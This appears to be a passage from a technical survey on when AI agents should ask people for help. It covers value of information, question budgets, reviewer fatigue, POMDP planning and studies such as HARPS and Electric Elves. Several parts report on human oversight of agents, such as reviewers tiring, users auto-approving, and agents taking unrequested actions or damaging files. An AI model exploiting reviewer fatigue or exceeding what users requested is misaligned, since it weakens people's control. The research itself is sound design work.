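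In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent never acts on a guess, so a late answer delays the task but doesn't spoil any work. An agent that does act on a guess may have more to undo with every step. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. Using four language models, they did more than 6,000 runs of 84 task variants whose instructions lacked some information. In some runs the model had the full instructions from the start, and in others it never got the missing information. In the rest, a message supplied that information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model usually needed with full instructions. The models could not ask questions, so the researchers controlled the timing.

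The missing information was the goal (what to produce), the input (where to find the data), a constraint, or background context. The table gives the success rates for goals and inputs on two of the three sets of tasks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks that use software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
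|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. Information about inputs still helped until about halfway, when it raised the success rate by only 0.03. These results come from just 18 combinations of model and task for goals and 28 for inputs.

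Gulati and colleagues also conclude that information arriving after the halfway point is worse than no information. The MCP-Atlas results clearly support this only for input information that arrives 90% of the way through a task, and the SWE-Bench Pro results contradict it, since even the messages that arrived last helped. On the third set of tasks, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the models usually failed even with full instructions, so timing made little difference.

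The researchers explain the decline by how much of the work depends on the missing information. If C(t) is the share of the actions taken by time t that depend on it, they propose that

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × [1 − C(t)]

Under the formula, an answer worth 10 at the start would be worth at most 6 once 40% of the actions depended on a guess. In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted data formatted for a spreadsheet, and the models assumed the wrong format. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and by the 90% point all three had finished the job in the wrong format. In another task, the instructions did not say which table held the customer records, but the models could usually find it by exploring the database. The formula assumes earlier actions can't be undone, but code is often easy to rewrite, which may be why late information still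 helped on SWE-Bench Pro.

The agent clearing the shared drive should ask what counts as an old folder before it starts, because that question is about the goal. It can wait to ask whether anyone needs a particular folder until just before deleting it, because none of its earlier work depends on the answer.

In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with the first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The MCP-Atlas results suggest that these questions came too late for learning the goal to help, but TheAgentCompany's own tasks showed no reliable effect of when the goal was clarified.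 GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded less often, in 3% of its sessions compared with 11%.

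## Help budgets and tired reviewers

A help budget limits how many questions an agent may ask over a period or a set of tasks. A designer can set one, such as two questions a day, without being able to estimate how much an interruption burdens the person. A budget that restricts the agent implies a minimum expected benefit for a question to be worth asking, just as a cap on a classifier's rejections implies a minimum for each rejection.

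### From a budget to a price

Suppose an agent faces five decisions, and answers would be worth 9, 6, 4, 1 and 0.5. With a budget of two questions, it should ask about the first two. It would choose the same two if it asked whenever an answer was worth more than a cutoff between 4 and 6. Economists call this cutoff the budget's shadow price. With a fixed query cost of c = 2 instead of a budget, the agent should ask about the first three.

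To see why a cutoff works, let vᵢ be the value of an answer about case i, let aᵢ be 1 if the agent asks about it and 0 if not, and let B be the budget. For any price λ of zero or more, every plan that stays within the budget satisfies

Σ aᵢvᵢ ≤ Σ aᵢ(vᵢ − λ) + λB

The right-hand side is largest when the agent asks wherever vᵢ is above λ. If this plan uses exactly B questions, the two sides are equal, so no other plan within the budget can do better.

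If each question also costs c = 2, a budget of two effectively adds between 2 and 4 to that cost. A budget of four adds nothing, because only three questions are worth asking. The agent should leave the fourth unused. The shadow price also shows whether a budget is too tight. Here the answer to a third question is worth 4, so the designer should allow it if a question costs the person less than 4.

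### Cases that arrive one at a time

Ranking the cases requires knowing all five values in advance. An agent usually has to decide about each case before it sees the next, and each question it asks leaves one fewer for later cases. Let V(k, b) be the expected value of having b questions for k future cases. With b questions left and k cases still to come, the agent should ask about the present case if an answer is worth more than V(k, b) − V(k, b − 1).

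The table gives these cutoffs for answers whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10.

| Cases still to come | Cutoff with one question left | Cutoff with two questions left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.42 | 5.79 |
| 3 | 6.95 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the five cases arrive in the order 4, 1, 9, 0.5, 6, the agent asks about the 9 and the 6, the best possible choice. If they arrive in the order 9, 6, 4, 1, 0.5, it asks about the 9, skips the 6 in case a higher value follows, and uses its last question on the 0.5. The cutoffs give the best average result, but no rule that decides on each case as it arrives can always match a choice made after seeing all five.

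Sharing a budget makes planning even harder, because the agent must also predict what others will need. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a service that must spread one long-term budget for tool calls over many users' requests. Agents that share one person face the same problem, as in Wang and colleagues' model.

### Budgets in customer service

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested help budgets on eight language models in four customer-service domains, with another model playing the user. They counted each question as between 1 and 3 units of attention. A question counted for more units if it was hard to read or if the agent could have managed without it.

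| Budget per task | Attention saved | Reward lost (points out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Agents kept 86% to 94% of the total reward under the budgets, but that figure makes the budgets look better than they were, because agents earned much of the reward without asking anything. The last column is a better measure of what agents lost under the budgets.

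The experiment also gives an estimate of the shadow price of attention. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of attention, roughly half the average for all questions. A user who values a unit of attention at more than about two points is therefore better off with a budget of three questions than with no limit. When the researchers valued each unit at three points, the three models that gained the most per unit of attention did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. Telling the models to ask sparingly saved only 16% of the attention.

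### Limiting missed help instead of questions

A fixed budget allows the same number of questions in an easy week as in a hard one. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how often the agent goes without help it needed, and minimizes the number of requests within that limit. "Support" in the paper includes tools and other sources of information as well as people.

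Let g be 1 if support would materially improve the agent's output and 0 otherwise. The missed-support error is the probability that the agent acts alone when g = 1. The problem is then to

minimize P(ask) subject to P(act alone | g = 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable share of misses. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is a threshold rule. The agent should ask when the probability that support would help, given the task and its own draft answer, is above a threshold τ\*. It may need to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold.

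In the proof, the agent meets the limit by catching at least a share 1 − ε of the cases where support would help. Each question adds that case's probability of benefit to the expected number of these cases caught, so the agent needs the fewest questions if it starts with the highest probabilities.

Suppose support has an 80% chance of helping in each of 100 cases, 40% in another 100, 10% in another 100 and 2% in the last 100. It would help in 132 of the 400 cases on average.

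| Acceptable share of misses | Questions needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 197 | 40% |
| 5% | 254 | 10% |
| 1% | 334 | 2% |

This limit also implies how much worse a miss is than a question. At a threshold of 10%, preventing one more miss takes ten more questions, so a designer who insists on a 5% limit is treating a miss as ten times as bad as a question. A designer who insists on a 1% limit is treating it as fifty times as bad.

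### Learning what the agent missed

An agent doesn't know the true probability that support would help. Kiyani and colleagues' online algorithm uses a score s between 0 and 1 as an estimate, and adjusts its threshold λ as cases arrive:

1. The agent drafts an answer and calculates s.
2. If s is at least λ, it asks. Otherwise it asks with a small probability μ.
3. If it asked, it compares its answers with and without support to find g.
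4. If support helped, it changes λ to λ − (η/p)(m − α).

Here α is the target share of misses, η sets the size of the adjustments, and p is the agent's probability of asking, either 1 or μ. The term m is 1 − μ if the score was below the threshold and 0 otherwise.

With α = 0.1, μ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.001 when support helps in a case above it, so the agent asks slightly less. When the agent asks at random in a case below the threshold and support helps, the threshold falls by 0.08. The fall is large because the agent checks only a tenth of the cases below the threshold, so each case it finds where support helps represents about ten such cases.

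Without the random questions, the threshold could only rise, because the agent would see its successes above it but not its misses below it. The agent would gradually stop asking. An agent that never asks when it is confident about a folder has the same problem, because it can't learn from the owners' answers that it is deleting folders people need.

The algorithm also adjusts the score to predict g better. This reduces unnecessary questions, but the guarantee on misses does not depend on it. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of misses stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate, even if the mix of cases changes. The margin shrinks slowly. With μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 95% confidence, it is about 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which support would have helped, and 6 points after 100,000. In their experiments, though, the share of misses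 settled near its target.

### Results in four applications

In the experiments, models could get help with medical diagnosis (test results and further history), questions about tables (database queries), household planning (the locations of objects) and competition mathematics (hints from a stronger model). Kiyani and colleagues first let three models decide for themselves when to ask. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its last column is calculated for a model that asks equally often but at random.

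| Task | Support would help | Model asked | Model missed | Random asking would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 34% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Tables | 19% | 46% | 43% | 54% |
| Household planning | 51% | 63% | 34% | 37% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 65% | 14% | 35% |

In diagnosis, the model was no better than chance at choosing when to ask for help. In mathematics it chose better, but it still asked for help on two-thirds of the problems, although help mattered in only one in 24.

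The researchers then set the algorithm's target share of misses to each model's own and compared how often the algorithm and the unaided model asked questions. The algorithm asked fewer questions in all 12 combinations of model and task when it used a score learned from a numerical summary of the task, and in 11 when it used a score that applied learned corrections to the model's stated confidence. Results with stated confidence alone were erratic, and the algorithm sometimes asked more questions than the unaided model.

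Because the targets matched the models' own performance, they allowed models not to ask in between 11% and 71% of the cases where asking would have helped. The results do not show how many questions a strict target such as 1% would require. Support came from datasets, tools and another model, so no live person had to answer.

### Counting misses without weighing them

The missed-support error gives every miss the same weight. Suppose the folder agent, with its usual losses, has 100 folders with q = 0.5, which it would leave in place, and 100 with q = 0.04, which it would delete.

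| | Agent would leave (q = 0.5) | Agent would delete (q = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer changes the action | 50% | 4% |
| Loss avoided if it does | 5 | 100 |
| Value of an answer | 2.5 | 4 |

An answer would change the agent's action for 54 folders on average. To miss fewer than 10% of these, the agent should ask about 98 of the folders it would otherwise leave and none of those it would otherwise delete. That leaves an expected loss of 405, nearly all of it from wrong deletions. If the agent instead asked the owners of 98 folders it would otherwise delete, the expected loss would be 258, even though it would miss about 93% of the folders where an answer would change its action.

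Weighting each miss by the loss it causes fixes this. The proof of the threshold rule still holds when the value of information replaces the probability of benefit, and the agent then ranks cases as it would under a help budget. Kiyani and colleagues leave this version to future work. Learning it online would probably take more data, since a few rare, large losses would dominate the estimates. A designer can partly fix the problem by setting g to 1 only for severe mistakes, such as wrong deletions.

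The count also leaves out cases where support turns a right answer wrong. In diagnosis, support corrected 10.6% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, but the model's accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.9%. Support must therefore have turned about 11% of its answers from right to wrong.

### When every request makes the reviewer less reliable

So far, a person's error rate has not depended on how often the agent asks. Suppose instead that one owner is responsible for 100 folders with q = 0.1, and that the owner's error rate is 0.2 percentage points for each request received that day. If the agent asks about n folders, then e = 0.002n. Each answer is still worth 4.5 − 14.5e, so the answers are worth n(4.5 − 0.029n) in total.

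| Folders asked about | Owner's error rate | Value of the answers | Value after query costs (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 8.6% | 139.9 | 53.9 |
| 78 | 15.6% | 174.6 | 18.6 |
| 86 | 17.2% | 172.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20% | 160 | −40 |

Even with a query cost of zero, the agent should ask about only 78 folders, because further questions would add errors to the other answers that outweigh their benefit. With the query cost included, the best number is 43. An agent that judged each question separately would continue to 86 and lose almost all the benefit. To stop at 43, it must add to c a shadow price on the owner's attention of about 1.25 per question, which accounts for the errors each question adds to the other answers.

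The same reasoning applies to safety alone. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a program that either lets a coding agent's action run or sends it to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, after which its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. Of the 125 test actions, Turan labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

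| Requests before reliability falls | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran if the program sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions run without review if the program sends too few to the reviewer, but sending too many uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless ones before some of the dangerous ones arrive. In this model, tiredness affects only later requests, so a program that could collect all the actions and present the riskiest first would lose nothing by sending every one. Most agents cannot do this because they need an answer about one action before they can take the next step.

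Turan stresses that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The safest shares are also high because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous. Fresh reviewers make mistakes too. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked records of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

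### Evidence from research on deferral

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a deferral system that tracks how many cases the person has already handled. The simulated person's performance improves briefly during warm-up, then declines. During training, FALCON raises the penalty for deferring when it exceeds its deferral budget and lowers the penalty when it stays under budget, so it finds the budget's shadow price by trial and error.

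The table shows accuracy on a photograph-labelling task, averaged over every possible split of the work between program and person. The other methods assume that the person's accuracy never changes.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% |

Sharing the work between the program and the person was more accurate than giving it all to either one when the person got tired, but not when the person's accuracy was nearly constant.

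People's accuracy changes during a working day. FALCON's designers cite a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

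Mou and colleagues trained a system to follow such changes and tested it on the recorded answers of three crowdworkers from CIFAR-10H, the photograph dataset used in earlier deferral experiments. It was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. Each test used only 200 answers, and the smallest gain could be due to chance.

These changes follow the time of day or the position in a session, so we can't conclude that the number of requests caused them. If people tire because of the hour, an agent with a help budget would gain more from asking earlier than from asking less often.

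A system that stops deferring to a tired person also stops seeing that person's answers, so it cannot tell when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm asks random questions for the same reason.

### Evidence from people who approve agents' work

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' submissions did not get smaller. This looks like declining scrutiny, but the figures do not measure how many defects the reviewers missed, so some of the change may be justified trust.

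Frequent requests can also drive people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the agent had automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. About a third of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and moving people between tasks to prevent fatigue.

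Fewer requests do not always lead to better decisions, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved or rejected every action. Others first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about whole categories such as spending and deleting. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who used them.

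Automatic permission explains little of this, because participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. The experiment does not rule out fatigue with more prompts, since eighteen may be too few to tire anyone and the groups' interfaces differed in other ways.

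## Planning questions over a sequence of actions

A help budget forces an agent to ration its questions. An agent can also ask fewer questions by looking for evidence itself first, but it has to plan more than one step ahead to tell when this is worthwhile.

### Looking before asking

Suppose the shared drive keeps a log of who opened each folder. Checking the log brings a loss of 0.5 and has a 0.6 probability of settling whether anyone needs the folder. Otherwise the log is inconclusive, and q stays at 0.1. Asking the owner brings a loss of 2 and always gets a correct answer.

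| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leave the folder | 4.5 |
| Check the log, and leave the folder if the log is inconclusive | 0.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.3 |
| Ask at once | 2 |
| Check the log, and ask if the log is inconclusive | 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the first three plans and asks at once. It finds the fourth plan only if it recognizes, before opening the log, that it could still ask afterwards. Checking the log first avoids a question 60% of the time, so it is worthwhile if the loss from checking is below 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

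The best plan again depends on q.

| q | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.008 | Delete |
| 0.008 to 0.02 | Check the log, and delete if it is inconclusive |
| 0.02 to 0.6 | Check the log, and ask if it is inconclusive |
| 0.6 to 0.83 | Check the log, and leave the folder if it is inconclusive |
| Above 0.83 | Leave |

The agent is still willing to ask when q is between 0.02 and 0.6, but it now has to ask about only 40% of those folders. It also checks some folders that it would otherwise have deleted or left alone without looking.

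### Partially observable Markov decision processes

The standard model for plans like these is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent cannot see the true state directly ("partially observable"), and the next state depends only on the present state and action ("Markov"). *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) describes the parts of the model.

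| Part | Folder example |
|---|---|
| States, s | Someone needs the folder, or nobody does |
| Actions, a | Delete, leave, check the log, ask |
| Observations, o | What the log shows, or what the owner replies |
| Transition probabilities | The chance that someone starts using the folder |
| Observation probabilities | The chance that the log is conclusive, or that the owner is right |
| Rewards, R(s, a) | −100 for deleting a needed folder, −2 for asking |

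The agent updates its belief b(s) at every step. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts how the state may have changed, and the rest of the formula applies Bayes' rule.

With t steps left, the most the agent can expect from belief b is

V_t(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V_{t−1}(b′)]

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and γ, the discount factor, reduces the weight of later rewards. A planner starts with the last step and works backwards.

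In this model, a question is an action that has a reward of −c, leaves the state unchanged and produces a reply as its observation. If γ = 1 and the agent makes only one choice after the reply, the expected value of asking exceeds that of the best immediate choice by VoI(Q) − c, the net value of information. The earlier rule is therefore the one-question case of the POMDP.

Lauri and colleagues illustrate longer plans with a well-known puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure door gains 10, opening the tiger door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent would still lose 6.5 on average by opening the other door (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). If it hears the tiger on the same side twice, it can be 97% sure, and opening the other door gains 6.7 on average.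 As with the two teams' naming schemes, the first piece of evidence is useful only because a second may follow.

### The oracular model

In *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2007) studied a simple version in which the agent gets no observations from the world. At each step, the agent can either act or, for a fixed penalty, learn the exact state from an oracle, which may be a person or a very accurate sensor. The agent mainly has to decide how long it can keep acting before its knowledge is too far out of date.

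Suppose an owner confirms that nobody needs a folder, but the agent won't delete it until later. Each day, there is a 1% chance that someone starts using it. After two days, q is 0.0199, so deleting the folder has an expected loss of 1.99, just below the loss of 2 from asking again. After three days, the expected loss is 2.97, so the agent should ask again.

Separating questions from other actions makes planning easier. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso (2008) solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of combinations of actions and states. Their method first works out what an agent that could always see the state would do, then weighs asking against acting. They acknowledged that this rarely finds the best plan, and added a deeper search that can get as close to the best plan as the designer wants, given enough computing time.

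### People who may be absent or wrong

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) replaces the oracle, which always replies and is always right, with office workers. A robot that is unsure where it is in a building can ask whoever is in the nearest office. Each person has an availability α, the probability of replying, and an accuracy η, the probability that a reply is correct (1 − e in the folder example). A question therefore gets a correct answer with probability αη, a wrong one with probability α(1 − η) and no answer with probability 1 − α.

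The model applies a penalty for a question only if the person replies, on the assumption that someone who does not answer was not bothered. If unanswered questions carry no penalty, low availability can never make asking a bad idea, because the agent can ask and, if it gets no answer, do what it would have done anyway. If an unanswered question about the folder instead carries a penalty of 1, asking is better than leaving the folder only when α is above 0.29.

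Silence can also be evidence. In the researchers' test problem, a robot heads for one of two places but ends up at the other a quarter of the time, and it can't tell which one it has reached. It then chooses between two moves. One gains 10 and the other loses 10, and which is which depends on where the robot is. There is a person at each place, and the robot loses 1 for each reply it gets. Suppose replies are always correct, but the first person replies 70% of the time and the second only 40%. Heading for the second person is worth about 8.0, compared with about 6.4 for the first. If the robot heads for the second person and gets no reply, it can be 86% sure that it arrived, because silence is more likely there. If it heads for the first and gets no reply, it can be only 60% sure.

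A noisy sensor gives a new reading each time, but Rosenthal and colleagues assume that asking the same person again produces no new information. If the listener in the tiger puzzle were a person who repeated the first answer, the agent would still be 85% sure after two answers. If it treated the answers as independent, it would open a door expecting to gain 6.7, when it should expect to lose 6.5.

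The robot can learn α and η as it works. In 5,000 runs of the test problem, it estimated availabilities of 67% and 41%, where the true values were 70% and 40%. These estimates can stay slightly wrong however long the robot continues, because a lost robot cannot be sure which person failed to answer. The researchers also used availability data from a survey of 78 offices to plan a route through part of their building. The planned route was longer but passed people who were more likely to be in. The researchers did not send a robot along it.

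### HARPS

Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *HARPS*, tested a richer model on people. A simulated drone searches for a moving target in an area one kilometre square. A person watching camera feeds can sketch and label landmarks on a map, and the drone can then ask questions such as whether the target is north of the farm. Catching the target adds 100 to the score, and each question subtracts 1, whether or not the person answers. The drone can move and ask in the same step, so it never stops to wait. Its planner assumes that the person's accuracy and availability are fixed and known in advance.

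With a simulated person who answered 90% of questions and was right 90% of the time, the drone caught the target in 82% of 250 ten-minute searches, compared with 63% without help. Burks and colleagues then had 36 people each help with three searches of up to 15 minutes.

| Form of help | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None (40 runs) | 47.5% |
| The person only answers questions | 77.8% |
| The person only volunteers information | 88.9% |
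| Both | 97.2% |

Every kind of help made a clear difference. The drone found four fewer targets when it relied on its own questions than when people told it whatever they thought useful. With 36 searches per row, that gap could be due to chance, but a real difference is plausible because the drone can only ask questions included in its planner, while a person may notice something those questions don't cover.

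People answered 57% of the questions on average, and some said it was hard to notice when the drone had asked one. Availability had no clear relationship with success. People who gave more accurate information tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about a tenth of the variation.

### Taking a decision back

In these models, the agent asks and then decides for itself. An agent that instead defers the decision to a person needs a plan in case the person never decides. In research on adjustable autonomy, which studies systems that vary how much they do on their own, the agent can take back a decision it has deferred.

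*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) shows why such planning matters, using the example of Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group in California. Each assistant decided, among other things, whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting. In the first version, an assistant that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after reaching the limit. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

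The researchers replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies. H(5)A, for example, gives the human five minutes to decide and then returns the decision to the agent. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. The agent calculates each strategy's expected utility from the quality of each party's decisions, the probability of a reply by each moment, and the losses from waiting and from taking step D.

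The folder example shows when the agent should take a decision back from a human. Suppose the agent defers to an owner who is always right, and each hour of waiting loses 1. The owner has an 80% chance of being at work and, if so, a 50% chance of deciding in any given hour. An absent owner never replies. A decision from the owner saves the 4.5 the agent would expect to lose by leaving the folder.

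| Hours of silence | Chance that the owner is at work | Chance of a decision in the next hour | Expected saving from one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 1.80 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 0.75 |

The agent should wait for three hours, then leave the folder. If it knew that the owner was at work, the saving would be 2.25 in every hour, and it should keep waiting until the owner replied. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the loss from waiting does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should not take it back.

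Meetings are different because the loss from waiting grows quickly once people have gathered. Users also took very different times to reply, averaging five minutes at their desks, an hour on a handheld device and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. The researchers' model gives these expected utilities:

| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides | User decides, however long it takes | User first, then agent |
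|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The last column is more informative because it shows that a temporary handover is worth a lot if the user is likely to reply soon, but nothing if the user is away and many people are waiting.

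Ten people used the new version in 2000, and over seven months the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the postponements themselves. Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the earlier blunders, but this was not a controlled comparison, and the users included the system's designers.

### Why exact planning is impractical

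The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With four actions and four possible observations at each step, there are 16 possible histories after one step and more than a million after five. The number of states can also grow exponentially, since 20 folders, each either needed or not, have more than a million combinations. The agent can plan for each folder separately only if the folders do not share an owner's attention or a help budget.

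No algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that efficient algorithms exist if the agent can see the state, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent can see it only partially. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, an efficient algorithm probably can't even guarantee a plan whose value is within a fixed factor of the best plan's.

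Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable for problems with up to a few dozen states. For anything larger, designers use approximations.

| Method | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the action with the best immediate reward | Any account of what an answer would be worth later |
| QMDP | Assumes that the agent will know the state after its next action | Any reason to prefer an informative action |
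| Point-based | Calculates values for a selected set of beliefs | Accuracy for beliefs far from that set |
| Sampling | Simulates many possible futures | Any assurance of finding the best plan in the time available |

QMDP can fail badly when an agent needs to ask. Suppose the folder agent can also wait an hour, at a loss of 0.1. QMDP assumes that the agent will know everything an hour later, so it values waiting above checking the log or asking. An hour later the agent knows no more than before, so it waits again. The oracular and office-worker models avoid this by using QMDP only to choose among actions other than asking.

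The user study showed the limits of HARPS's sampling. Each landmark a person sketched gave the drone more questions to consider. In three of the four searches with the most sketches (11 to 14 each), the drone repeated the same routes and the search failed.

A planner can also consider observations only where they matter. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) lets a planner ignore what the agent might observe at a given point if this lowers the expected value by no more than a fraction κ. Ignoring every observation would reduce the million histories in the five-step example to 1,024. The method did better than existing planners on several standard problems, but its guarantee is loose. With κ = 1% and a discount factor of 0.95, the total loss over a long task could reach 20% of the highest possible value. Many language-model agents simplify further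 by considering one question at a time, which in the folder example would mean asking the owner before checking the log.

### What the designer must know about the person

A POMDP needs a probability for every reply in every state, including no reply. The four models fill in these numbers differently.

| Model | Does the person reply? | Is the reply right? | Loss if there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
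| Oracular | Always | Always | Does not arise |
| Office workers | With probability α | With probability η | None |
| HARPS | With a fixed probability | With a fixed probability | The usual query cost |
| Electric Elves | After a random delay | Always | Grows with the wait |

The designer must also decide whether asking the same person a second question adds evidence, and whether the person's errors depend on the state.

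A rough estimate of the person's accuracy may be good enough. Burks and colleagues varied both the simulated person's true accuracy and the accuracy that the drone assumed, from 30% to 95%. The true accuracy affected the results, but the assumed accuracy had no clear effect, apart from a slight advantage when the drone underestimated the person. Each combination had only 50 runs, so the test could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

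Some behaviour does not fit these parameters. One participant in the user study deliberately gave the drone false information to steer it away from a town it kept searching, and the drone's model treated this as an honest mistake.

Electric Elves let users set such rules directly. A user could forbid the assistant from acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting, or from moving any meeting to lunchtime, and the planner then found the best strategy that obeyed the rule. The designer did not need to estimate how well the user would have decided in those cases.

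## Language-model agents that estimate the value of a question

A planner needs a probability for every reply, but nobody writes such a table for a request in ordinary language. A language model can supply rough numbers itself. Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the finished projects" on the shared drive. The agent can work through six steps:

1. List what the user might mean.
2. Give each meaning a weight. Together, the weights are its belief.
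3. Score each possible action under each meaning.
4. Draft some questions, and predict how a user with each meaning would reply.
5. For each question, update the weights after each predicted reply, find the best action, and average the results.
6. Subtract the query cost, then ask the best question if its net value is positive. Otherwise, act.

The table gives the losses for three possible meanings.

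| Action | User wants everything deleted (0.6) | User wants everything archived (0.3) | User wants only duplicates deleted (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 0 | 40 | 100 | 22 |
| Archive everything | 5 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Delete only duplicates | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

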